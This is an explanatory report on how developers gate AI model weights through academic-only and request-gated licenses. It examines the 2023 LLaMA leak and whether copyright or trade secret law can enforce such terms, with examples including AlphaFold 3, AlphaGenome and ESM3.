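# Enforcing academic-only and request-gated licenses for AI model weights

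## What academic-only and request-gated licenses are

An academic-only license allows universities and similar non-commercial bodies, but not companies, to use an AI model. Developers often combine it with request-gated release, in which anyone who wants the model must apply and be approved by the developer before downloading it. In return, the recipient promises to use the model only for non-commercial work and, in most cases, not to share the file. After the download, the developer has only this promise to rely on. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked within days of its gated release in 2023, yet Google DeepMind has since gated access to a major biological model.

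### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A neural network turns input into output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Training is expensive, but copying the trained weights costs next to nothing. The largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, according to the *ESM3* announcement from Biohub, the non-profit research organization that now maintains the model. The smallest version has 1.4 billion weights, which at two bytes each make a file of about 2.8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

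Anyone who has a model's weights and the code that reads them can run the model. According to the instructions for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, the user installs the code, puts the weights in a folder, writes the protein's sequence into a text file and enters one command. The computation happens on the user's own machine, so Google cannot shut it off and has no log of it.

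This is also why release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that hosting sites can take a public model down, which is a real obstacle to casual misuse. A determined person can still get the model from someone who kept a copy. A gated model has fewer holders, but the developer can still order a recipient to delete the file without being able to see whether they have done so.

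### The range from open to closed

Bengio and colleagues sort releases into seven levels, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may use freely. Their scheme has no separate level for weights that people must apply for. A division into five types works better for licensing questions.

| Type of release | What the user must do | What the user gets | Example |
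|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Download | Weights and code, for almost any purpose | ESMC 6B |
| Click-through | Accept terms and fill in a few fields | Weights and code, with limits on use | AlphaGenome |
| Request-gated | Apply and wait for approval | Weights and code, with limits on use | AlphaFold 3 |
| Hosted access | Open an account and send inputs | Outputs only | ESM3, largest version |
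| Closed | No general route in | Nothing | AlphaProteo |

The open and closed ends of the range both need a qualification. Biohub released ESMC 6B, a protein language model, in 2026 under the MIT license, according to its paper *A world model of protein biology*. That license is a short text that permits commercial use and resale. On the strictest definition, though, a fully open model also comes with its training data. AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's protein design model, is closed to the public, but Bengio and colleagues report that select researchers have access.

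Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, built AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together in three dimensions. Anyone can download the code, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form limits the weights to people at non-commercial organizations whom Google approves at its sole discretion.

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, takes a DNA sequence of up to a million letters and predicts, among other things, how active its genes are and what a mutation would change. The company's page *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, on the main website for sharing models, offers the weights for non-commercial use to anyone who logs in, fills in the required fields and accepts the terms.

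ESM3 generates new proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, structure and function. Its original developer, EvolutionaryScale, offered three sizes of the model through a hosted service, the largest with 98 billion weights, but released only the smallest for download.

Google processes AlphaGenome requests immediately and aims to answer AlphaFold 3 requests in two to three business days. That delay is the practical difference between click-through and request-gated release, because it gives someone time to refuse a request.

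"Academic-only" is a loose label. The AlphaFold 3 form is also open to non-profit institutes, government bodies and journalists. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) also cover individuals whose purpose is non-commercial. The press uses terms even more loosely. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) uses "open-sources" for weights that no company may use.

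All three models have become more open over time. AlphaFold 3 began as a web server, and Google DeepMind added the code and the gated weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). AlphaGenome was available only as a hosted service until January 2026. To get the small ESM3 model, users first had to fill in a form on EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* with their name, affiliation and intended use, and tick a box promising non-commercial use only. Biohub later recruited EvolutionaryScale's team and now offers the same model under the MIT license, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. An unsure developer has good reason to start with a gate, because it can loosen its terms at any time, but tightening them doesn't affect copies already released.

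### Why developers gate, and which reasons they give

Google DeepMind first defended the server-only release of AlphaFold 3 as a balance between access for research and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress. The server would not predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs, and Isomorphic Labs uses the model for drug discovery. Access to the AlphaGenome Atlas, a resource related to AlphaGenome, is similarly split. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that it is free for non-commercial users and that commercial access will follow on Google Cloud.

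Google also says it wants to know who holds copies of the AlphaFold 3 weights. Each weights file contains an identifier unique to one application for access, and Google keeps the application and download records to monitor compliance and investigate violations.

There is little evidence that DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 for safety, although that is the reason outsiders most often assume. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports that DeepMind never explicitly cited biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. The closest statement it identifies is a line in the press release about consulting 50 experts on capabilities and risks. DeepMind had explicitly cited potentially unsafe applications when it earlier withheld parts of AlphaMissense, a model of genetic mutations.

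The ESM developers address safety by means other than gating access to the weights. They removed virus data from the training set of the small ESM3 model. For the 2026 models, Biohub carried out a risk assessment and then released the weights to everyone. Its free hosted platform blocks sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, but researchers who need them can request elevated access.

The safety argument for gating weights comes mostly from people outside these companies. *Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that general-purpose language models serve a broad public, whereas advanced protein models have capabilities that only a small community of researchers legitimately needs. It argues that releasing protein models openly therefore brings modest extra benefit, while lowering the expertise and resources a malicious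 actor would need to engineer something dangerous. The paper proposes reserving high-risk models for trusted researchers at institutions with adequate biosecurity and leaving lower-risk work open. It considers three ways to do this: government regulation, self-governance by the research community, and technical measures such as leaving pathogen sequences out of the training data.

Leaving data out of training is a weak safeguard once people have the weights. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers took Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, and recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training it further on such viruses. If people who hold the weights can undo the filter, it matters who they are. But the "small community" may be large. DeepMind counted more than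 3,000 scientists using AlphaGenome's hosted service before the weights came out. A gate that let all of them through would create thousands of copies, any of which could leak.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends verified downloads, modeled on biomedical data repositories such as the UK Biobank, for models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, supports managed access to high-risk biological data, meaning that only vetted users can get it. However, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological questions AI models should refuse, observes that nobody has systematically deployed checks on institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

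### The case for openness

The strongest complaint about AlphaFold 3 was about reproducibility. DeepMind published the paper in 2024 without the code or weights, so other scientists could not run the model themselves, and DeepMind's server limited the number and kind of predictions they could make. After the criticism, DeepMind promised a release within six months.

Gated weights can let a university laboratory check a result while excluding a scientist at a small biotechnology company who wants to do the same. Bengio and colleagues list wider benefits of open weights: groups that cannot afford to train a model can adapt one, more people can look for its flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. A request-gated release preserves some of these benefits for approved applicants.

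A gate may protect less once comparable models are openly available. Biohub reports that ESMFold2, its freely downloadable structure predictor, matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests. If that holds in general use, the AlphaFold 3 gate can do little for safety, since someone Google turned away could use ESMFold2 instead. It may still protect Google's commercial position, though less than it did in 2024.

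### How common restrictions are

Most popular models on Hugging Face have permissive licenses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. They found an explicit license for 425 of them (85%), but a policy listing forbidden uses for only 106 (21.2%). Permissive open-source licenses covered 61.4% of the models, and custom licenses with use restrictions covered 17.8%. These figures describe terms of use, not how many developers screen applicants, and the sample excludes models like AlphaFold 3, whose weights Google distributes directly.

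Restrictions look even rarer among biological models. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard, and another in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Chan and colleagues, who draw on the same research, say that 57 tools were assessed. The percentages therefore represent about 13 tools, eight of them fully open source, which is a small sample for a figure that policy papers repeat. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get.

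### Four questions about enforceability

People who call a license "unenforceable" may mean several different things. A developer may be unable to stop a leak and yet well able to sue over it, or may have a perfect legal claim and no idea whom to bring it against. It helps to ask four things separately:

1. Can the terms, and the measures around them, prevent a breach?
2. Can they reveal that a breach has happened?
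3. Can they identify who did it?
4. Can they yield a remedy, such as damages or a court order?

A developer that offers hosted access has a fair chance of enforcing its terms, because it keeps the weights on its own computers, can log what each account does, and can close an account the same day. Once it hands over the weights, it loses those powers and has to rely on the license instead. Chae and colleagues observe that developers of downloadable models often lack practical means to monitor, detect or remedy what happens downstream, even where their terms are legally sound. *Beyond the Binary* goes further, concluding from the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a ban in the license that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. That conclusion is about models anyone could download, though. The developer of a gated model has a list of who received the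 weights, and recipients who know they are on it have some reason to be careful.

The answers can also differ between two models from the same company. Google may be able to use the identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file to tell whose copy leaked, but only after somebody finds the leaked file. AlphaGenome's terms allow recipients to pass the weights on to other non-commercial users, so even if Google traced a copy to the person who first downloaded it, that person might not have broken any rule.

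## The LLaMA leak of 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could download with the company's approval. A week later, anyone could get the files through a file-sharing network. Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

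The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and people wanted them because they performed very well for their size. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA beat OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

### What the gate checked

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered case-by-case access to academic researchers, to people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organizations, and to industry research laboratories. The license covered only non-commercial research.

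Meta said the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse." Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, gave a more defensive reason. Three months before LLaMA's release, Meta had taken down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism of its false and sometimes offensive output. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that when someone asked LeCun why LLaMA needed a form, he pointed to the critics who had said Galactica would "destroy the fabric of society." If that was the motive, the form was partly a way to avoid another public outcry, which is much easier than keeping files away from a determined person.

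Applicants for Meta's *LLaMA* weights filled out a Google form linked in the instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Meta emailed each approved applicant a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server checks before it sends the file. The recipient pasted the address into a short script, which downloaded the weights.

Meta did not publish how it verified affiliations, who reviewed the forms or its grounds for refusal. It apparently did reject some applicants, as 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts had complained of rejections for no apparent reason. But there is no public evidence that Meta checked anything that would predict a leak.

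Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let the recipient "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for non-commercial research, and required anyone who distributed a copy to include the license and a copyright notice. It did not flatly ban redistribution. The leaker probably still broke the terms, because the license was personal to the recipient and did not allow sublicensing, and posting the files on a public message board is hard to describe as the poster's own research. But Meta would have had to argue this, which a plain ban on redistribution would have made unnecessary. The license's definition of "Software" also lists programs, algorithms and code but does not mention weights.

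LeCun made the terms even less clear by posting that Meta was releasing all the models to the research community under GPL v3, an open-source license that permits commercial use and redistribution. He was probably thinking of the code, which Meta did open-source.

It is uncertain how many people Meta approved for access to LLaMA. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon received over 100,000 requests. Meta (2023) confirmed the second figure when it announced the next version, Llama 2, on July 18. That total covers almost five months, nearly all of them after the leak, and it counts applications, not approvals. The two figures don't give a reliable approval rate (it would be about 4%), because the 4,000 may describe only the first group of recipients. Meta never disclosed how many people had applied, or how many held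 a copy, on the day the files leaked.

### How the files spread

Accounts of the leak differ by a day. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday, March 3. An internal memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, gives the same date for the leak. But Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the first post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, March 2. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones can't explain the difference. Perhaps the first post went up on Thursday and most people noticed it on Friday. March 3 is the safer date because only one outlet gives the earlier time. The gate had lasted a week at most.

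The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine reported that the first post offered only the smallest and largest models, while *Runaway LLaMA* describes a leak of the entire package.

Someone then submitted a pull request to Meta's own code page, proposing an edit that Meta could accept or reject. The edit would have replaced Meta's application form with the torrent link, and the submitter described it in the title as a way to "save bandwidth."

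Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), helped spread the files and described how in an interview he gave to The Verge on March 6, whose transcript he published. He said he had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. They included the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the whole set would take roughly 18 minutes at that speed.

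He publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Within ninety minutes of starting on a replacement, he had copied the files to a commercial storage service that did not charge for downloads and changed Meta's script to fetch them from there. More than 140,000 people viewed his announcement, and he assumed that thousands of them downloaded the model. By then, too many people had the files for disabling Meta's link to matter.

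At first, few people had a computer that could run LLaMA. Even the smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but within days users were running it on a single gaming graphics card. The Google memo includes a timeline of later developments.

| Date in 2023 | Development |
|---|---|
| March 12 | Artem Andreenko runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, though too slowly to be practical |
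| March 13 | Stanford researchers release Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions |
| March 18 | Georgi Gerganov runs LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| March 19 | A team from several universities releases Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA for about $300 in training costs |
| March 28 | The chip company Cerebras trains models of its own from scratch, so developers no longer depend on LLaMA |

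### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta didn't deny the leak. On March 6, it told Reuters that it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers, as Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meanwhile, it sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights.

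On June 6, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated," given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They also accused Meta of failing to do any meaningful risk assessment.

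The charge that Meta's vetting was minimal comes from *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the press release that Senator Josh Hawley's office issued with the letter. In the letter, the senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against redistribution. They evidently didn't know how Meta had vetted anyone, and seem to have inferred from the leak that the vetting was poor. The leak is weak evidence of that, because even a careful check of someone's affiliation can let through a real researcher who decides to share the file.

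The senators' most useful question was whether Meta had considered offering hosted access instead of distributing the weights, either through an API (a connection that lets outside programs use the model) or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. They asked Meta to answer by June 15. Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter, and Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

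### Two readings of the leak

Some people took the leak as proof that gating access cannot contain a model's weights. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and ended up "in the worst place of all." He said the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more worried about future releases. He wrote in his newsletter that each widely distributed model is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous capability, and that Meta had an incentive to keep releasing models because openness set it apart from its rivals.

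The Google memo also called control "a fiction," but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that Google should publish some weights of its own, because anyone who wanted a model for a forbidden purpose could pick one of the free ones.

Others thought research access justified the risk. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA could help people produce spam or disinformation, but that it was less capable than the largest commercial models and not dramatically bigger than those already open. He preferred to regulate how models are used rather than whether they are available. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released a better model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to how fast language models spread.

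These people were partly answering different questions. Meserole addressed whether the gate worked, which it plainly didn't, while Manning addressed whether its failure did much harm. Manning's answer depended on how capable LLaMA was, so a developer can't apply it to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Who still kept to the license

The license still mattered after the leak. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that Stanford's team was holding back Alpaca's trained weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, and called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

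Some developers shared models built on LLaMA without redistributing Meta's weights. They published only the difference, Δ = W′ − W, where W is the original set of weights and W′ is the set after further training. Someone who already has LLaMA can add Δ to its weights to get the new model, but Δ is useless without them. Vicuna was released this way to comply with Meta's license.

Eric Wang's Alpaca-LoRA project used a more compact method called low-rank adaptation, which stores the changes to a table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full difference has about 16.8 million entries, while two tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. The thin tables take little compute to train, and the small file that holds them is easy to send.

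The Google memo's author believed that such updates were independent of Meta's license and that anyone could share them. He was a researcher, not a lawyer, and Meta's license also covers derivative works, which might include an update file. The bigger, practical weakness was that the developers respected the gate but could not make their users do the same. A published difference is useful only to people who have the original weights, and after March 3 that included everyone who had downloaded the torrent.

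Companies were more exposed to enforcement than individuals. According to the memo, individuals "are not constrained by licenses to the same degree as corporations," because nobody is likely to pursue a hobbyist. A company that built a product on LLaMA would have been breaking the non-commercial term in public. This may be one reason developers went to the expense of building substitutes instead of using the leaked weights. The start-up Together, for instance, ran RedPajama, a project that recreated LLaMA's training data so that people could train open models on it.

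### Meta drops the screening

Meta stopped restricting its models to researchers within about five months of the leak. A week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that the next version would be available to businesses. Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, free for research and commercial use.

Robison reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough* (2023) that companies with 700 million or more monthly users still had to ask Meta for a license. The terms prohibited using Llama 2's output to improve other language models, according to Meta's Hugging Face page for the model. Users also still had to give their contact details. In *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, more than the figure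 it gave for almost five months of the original LLaMA. Meta has kept the request form although it no longer screens applicants, and *Request Access to Llama Models* asks for a legal name, date of birth, organization and job title.

There is little direct evidence that the leak forced Meta to release Llama 2 openly. When Meta announced Llama 2, it cited the demand for the first model and what researchers had built with it, but did not mention the leak. Zuckerberg was already arguing that open release was the best approach while models remained limited, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. The leak did show Meta how much it could gain from open release. According to the Google memo, Meta was "the one clear winner" because thousands of outsiders were improving a design that Meta could fold back into its own products. A company that sells access to its model, or that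 has a drug-discovery business to protect, would not benefit from a leak in the same way.

### How much the case proves

The LLaMA leak shows that one recipient is enough to defeat a request gate. A copy of the weights got out within a week, and cutting off the source did not recover it. A single case can't show how often gated weights leak. Estimating that would also require counting the gated releases that did not leak.

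The leak does not show that a smaller group of recipients would also have leaked the weights. Suppose Meta really did have 4,000 recipients and each, independently, had one chance in 4,000 of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With 100 recipients and the same individual odds, it would be about 2.5%. Better checks might have lowered the individual odds too, but it's hard to tell by how much without knowing who leaked the files and why. LLaMA was also an unusually tempting target because it was a general-purpose language model that thousands of hobbyists wanted to run at home.

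A gate can also fail without a leak. *Runaway LLaMA* describes BasedGPT, a chatbot that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built on LLaMA. Users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta had approved his request, and protections against redistribution would not have stopped him from building the chatbot.

The leak was easy to detect because the leaker posted the files publicly. If a recipient had privately passed them to a friend at a company, Meta might never have found out, and there is no way to tell from the LLaMA case how often that happens.

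Meta could probably have identified the leaker, or at least the application behind the leaked copy. Presser found a personal download link in the copy, not the unique code for tracking leakers that Analytics India Magazine reported. Meta's instructions told recipients to paste their link into the download script, so the leaker had probably just uploaded the script with the other files. Presser thought that Meta only had to compare the link with its list of links sent. Meta must also have known which link it was when it disabled it, unless it disabled all of them at once. A match would have identified an approved applicant, but not necessarily the person who made the post, because someone else could have had access to the applicant's email or files. A more careful leaker would have left the script out, and nothing in the public record suggests that the weights themselves carried a mark.

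Meta has never said whether it traced the link, and it has not announced any action against the leaker, so the case did not test whether a court would have enforced the license. Even a win against the leaker would not have bound the thousands of people who downloaded the files from the torrent without applying to Meta. They had not clicked to accept any agreement, and the license granted rights only "under Meta's copyright interests." Meta's claim against them would therefore have depended largely on whether it held a copyright in the weights.

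## Finding a legal right in the weights

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so LLaMA's license did not bind the people who took the weights from the torrent. A property right such as copyright binds even people who have never dealt with the owner. It therefore makes sense to find out whether the developer has any such right in the weights before drafting the terms.

A copyright license is permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, so a recipient who goes beyond it may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a promise. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that AI companies probably hold no copyright in their weights. Without copyright, they write, a traditional open-source license becomes "relatively meaningless." The developer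 then has to rely on a contract, parts of which copyright preemption may override in the United States.

*Licences for local AI models* (2025), a note from the Austrian law firm Schönherr, reaches a similar conclusion about Austrian law. It adds that the developer would have to prove that a contract existed, which the user has little reason to admit.

### The US copyright argument, step by step

US copyright protects only original works, meaning that the author must have contributed at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), where it held that an ordinary telephone directory did not qualify. Effort alone doesn't count, so a developer can't claim copyright in weights merely because they took months and expensive computing to produce.

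The creativity must also come from a human. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, as Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* reports. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. Its 2023 guidance compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words.

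Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. The developer chooses the data and the method, and the training program starts from random numbers. It measures the model's errors on a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.2. If the developer ran the program again with the same data and settings but different random starting numbers, it would produce different weights that worked about as well. Henderson and Lemley conclude that people control the weights no more closely than a user controls the output of a prompt, and perhaps less.

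Even a human-made work gets no protection for its functional parts. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation," whatever form it takes. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system covered the book's text but not the system.

*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces the rule through later software cases. In *Lotus v. Borland*, for instance, an appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet's menu of commands because the menu was the means of operating the program. McCabe treats weights the same way, as internal states that let a system make predictions and that nobody reads as expression. On this view, Congress deliberately left such things unprotected so that competitors could reuse them.

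An obvious objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it and it exists to make a machine work. Someone who copies leaked weights also copies the whole file exactly, whereas the defendants in many of the software cases copied only an interface. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights aren't a translation of anything a person wrote. Their answer is good on authorship but weaker on function, because object code is at least as functional as weights, so the lack of a human author is probably the bigger obstacle to protecting weights.

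Developers could try three ways around it:

- **The weights as a compilation.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material that the compiler doesn't own. But most developers select training data with automatic filters, often starting from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even if the dataset qualified, the developer would have to show that the weights were substantially similar to it, which they rarely are.
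- **The weights as a container.** A developer could write some text, train the model until it memorized it, and claim that anyone who copied the weights had copied the text. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious. They also doubt that any AI company would argue it in court, since authors use the same argument against AI companies.
- **The code.** The software that runs a model is probably protected, but it is usually simple and users can replace it. This would help Google little with AlphaFold 3, since anyone can already download the code.

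### The case for protecting weights

The best argument for copyright rests on the many choices people make in developing a model. A development team designs the network, picks and balances the data, defines what counts as an error, decides when to stop training, and chooses which of several trained versions to release. The Copyright Office has accepted some claims of this kind. It registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an entirely AI-generated image, after the applicant showed how much control went into placing each piece, according to Daily Journal. It also registered a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, as a compilation, but refused protection for the individual AI-generated images.

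A narrow copyright in selection and arrangement might be enough to enforce a gate against someone who leaks the weights, because a leaker copies the whole file, including any protected arrangement in it. The same copyright is of little use against a rival who builds something similar.

It is hard to show where the human choices appear in the weights file. Nobody can point to the numbers that express a developer's taste in training data, whereas the arrangement of the pieces in the AI-generated image "A Single Piece of American Cheese" is visible to anyone. Developers also make most of these choices to reduce errors, so the choices are functional.

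The copyright argument is therefore stronger for some models than for others. Writing thousands of sample conversations to give a chatbot a distinctive personality involves expressive choices, even if a program turns them into numbers. But a team that trains a model on measured protein structures is working with facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and will choose whatever settings best predict new structures. Copyright is therefore probably a poor basis for enforcing a gated license on a biological model like AlphaFold 3.

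As of December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its model terms. The lawsuits surveyed in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, concern whether AI companies may train on other people's copyrighted works without permission. When Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA, it relied on a copyright that no court had confirmed.

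### Trade secret law

Trade secret law protects useful information and doesn't require a human author, so it avoids both of copyright's main problems. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog Written Description, says that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets and that AI companies already treat them that way.

The federal definition is in U.S. Code's *Title 18*. A developer would have to show that:

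1. the weights are business, scientific, technical or similar information, in any form;
2. the developer "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret"; and
3. the weights have economic value because other people who could profit from them don't generally know them and can't readily work them out by proper means.

The developer must then show misappropriation, meaning that someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret. "Improper means" of acquiring it include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Because misrepresentation counts, a company employee who poses as an academic to get gated weights may be liable before sharing them with anyone.

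This statute allows reverse engineering and independent development, so Biohub didn't violate it by building ESMFold2, its open rival to AlphaFold 3. Releasing ESMFold2 doesn't reveal AlphaFold 3's weights, although it may reduce their value.

EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, notes that courts want to know exactly what is secret, why secrecy makes it valuable, and how the defendant got it. Weights are easy to identify as the secret because they are a specific file. EACCNY also reports the first criminal conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, in *United States v. Ding* (2026). But Ding was a Google engineer who took his employer's secrets, so the case offers little guidance for a developer that deliberately sends its weights to outsiders.

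#### Fifty recipients or five thousand

A developer can share a trade secret without losing protection if the recipients must keep it confidential. The statute sets no maximum number of recipients, so the developer's precautions matter more than how many people receive the secret.

Suppose a developer gives the weights to 50 laboratories. It knows who runs each one, every recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement, and each has a personal download link. A court would probably find these measures reasonable, since companies share designs with suppliers in much the same way.

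The same measures could still be enough with 5,000 recipients, but the developer would have more to prove. If staff approved applications in bulk, or ignored reports of copies being passed around, a defendant could argue that the developer had in effect published the weights. The defendant in *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls* made a similar argument about the design of a minicomputer. It claimed that almost 6,000 people had had access to the drawings by the time of the trial, through "relatively unrestricted and uncontrolled distribution," according to the opinion on Casemine. A developer with thousands of recipients should expect this argument and be able to produce a confidentiality promise from each of them.

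The recipient's promise has to include keeping the weights secret. According to Written Description, courts place a lot of importance on passwords and on terms that restrict users. But some courts have held that a software company lost protection for features users could see, because it released them without a confidentiality term. A license that only forbids commercial use has a similar gap, since a recipient could post the weights for other researchers without making money.

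Existing licenses differ a good deal on this test. LLaMA's license let recipients distribute copies for non-commercial research, which would have made it hard for Meta to argue that it was keeping the weights secret. Google probably has an even weaker case for AlphaGenome, because it grants requests immediately and lets recipients pass the weights to other non-commercial users. It has a better case for AlphaFold 3, where it approves each applicant, marks each file and keeps download records.

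#### After the file is public

A recipient who posts the weights in breach of a duty of secrecy is liable because the weights were still secret when they were posted. A court can award the developer's actual losses and the leaker's unjust gains. If the leaker acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. The statute also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if an act furthering the offense took place in the United States.

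The developer's position against everyone else weakens as the file spreads. The closest precedent is a long dispute over DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association said the program contained its trade secrets and sued people who had put it online, including Andrew Bunner. A trial court ordered them to stop. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California considered whether such an order violated free speech, and the case then returned to the court of appeal.

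In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (Premo, 2004), the court of appeal ruled against the association. The first posting of the code had not been enough to end its secrecy. But as *California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful* explains, there was evidence that so many people had distributed the code by the time the association asked for an order that it had probably stopped being a secret.

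Under the reasoning in *Bunner*, a file that spent an hour on an obscure site might still be secret, which leaves the developer a little time to respond. LLaMA's weights were almost certainly no longer secret after the first few days. Wright states the rule more strictly in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, writing that protection ends "the moment secrecy is lost," including through a leak.

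The developer must also prove what the stranger knew. A stranger who acquires the weights is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that another person had obtained them by improper means. A stranger who uses or shares the weights is liable if they knew or had reason to know at the time that the weights came from a person who had used improper means to get them or owed a duty to keep them secret.

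The people who downloaded LLaMA from a message board advertising a leak had reason to suspect a breach. Someone who found a renamed copy months later, on a respectable site and under a permissive license, might have had none. Anyone who keeps using the weights after reading a letter from the developer can no longer plead ignorance, but by then the weights may no longer be secret. Trade secret law is therefore most useful against the first few people who receive a leaked file, and of little use once many people have it.

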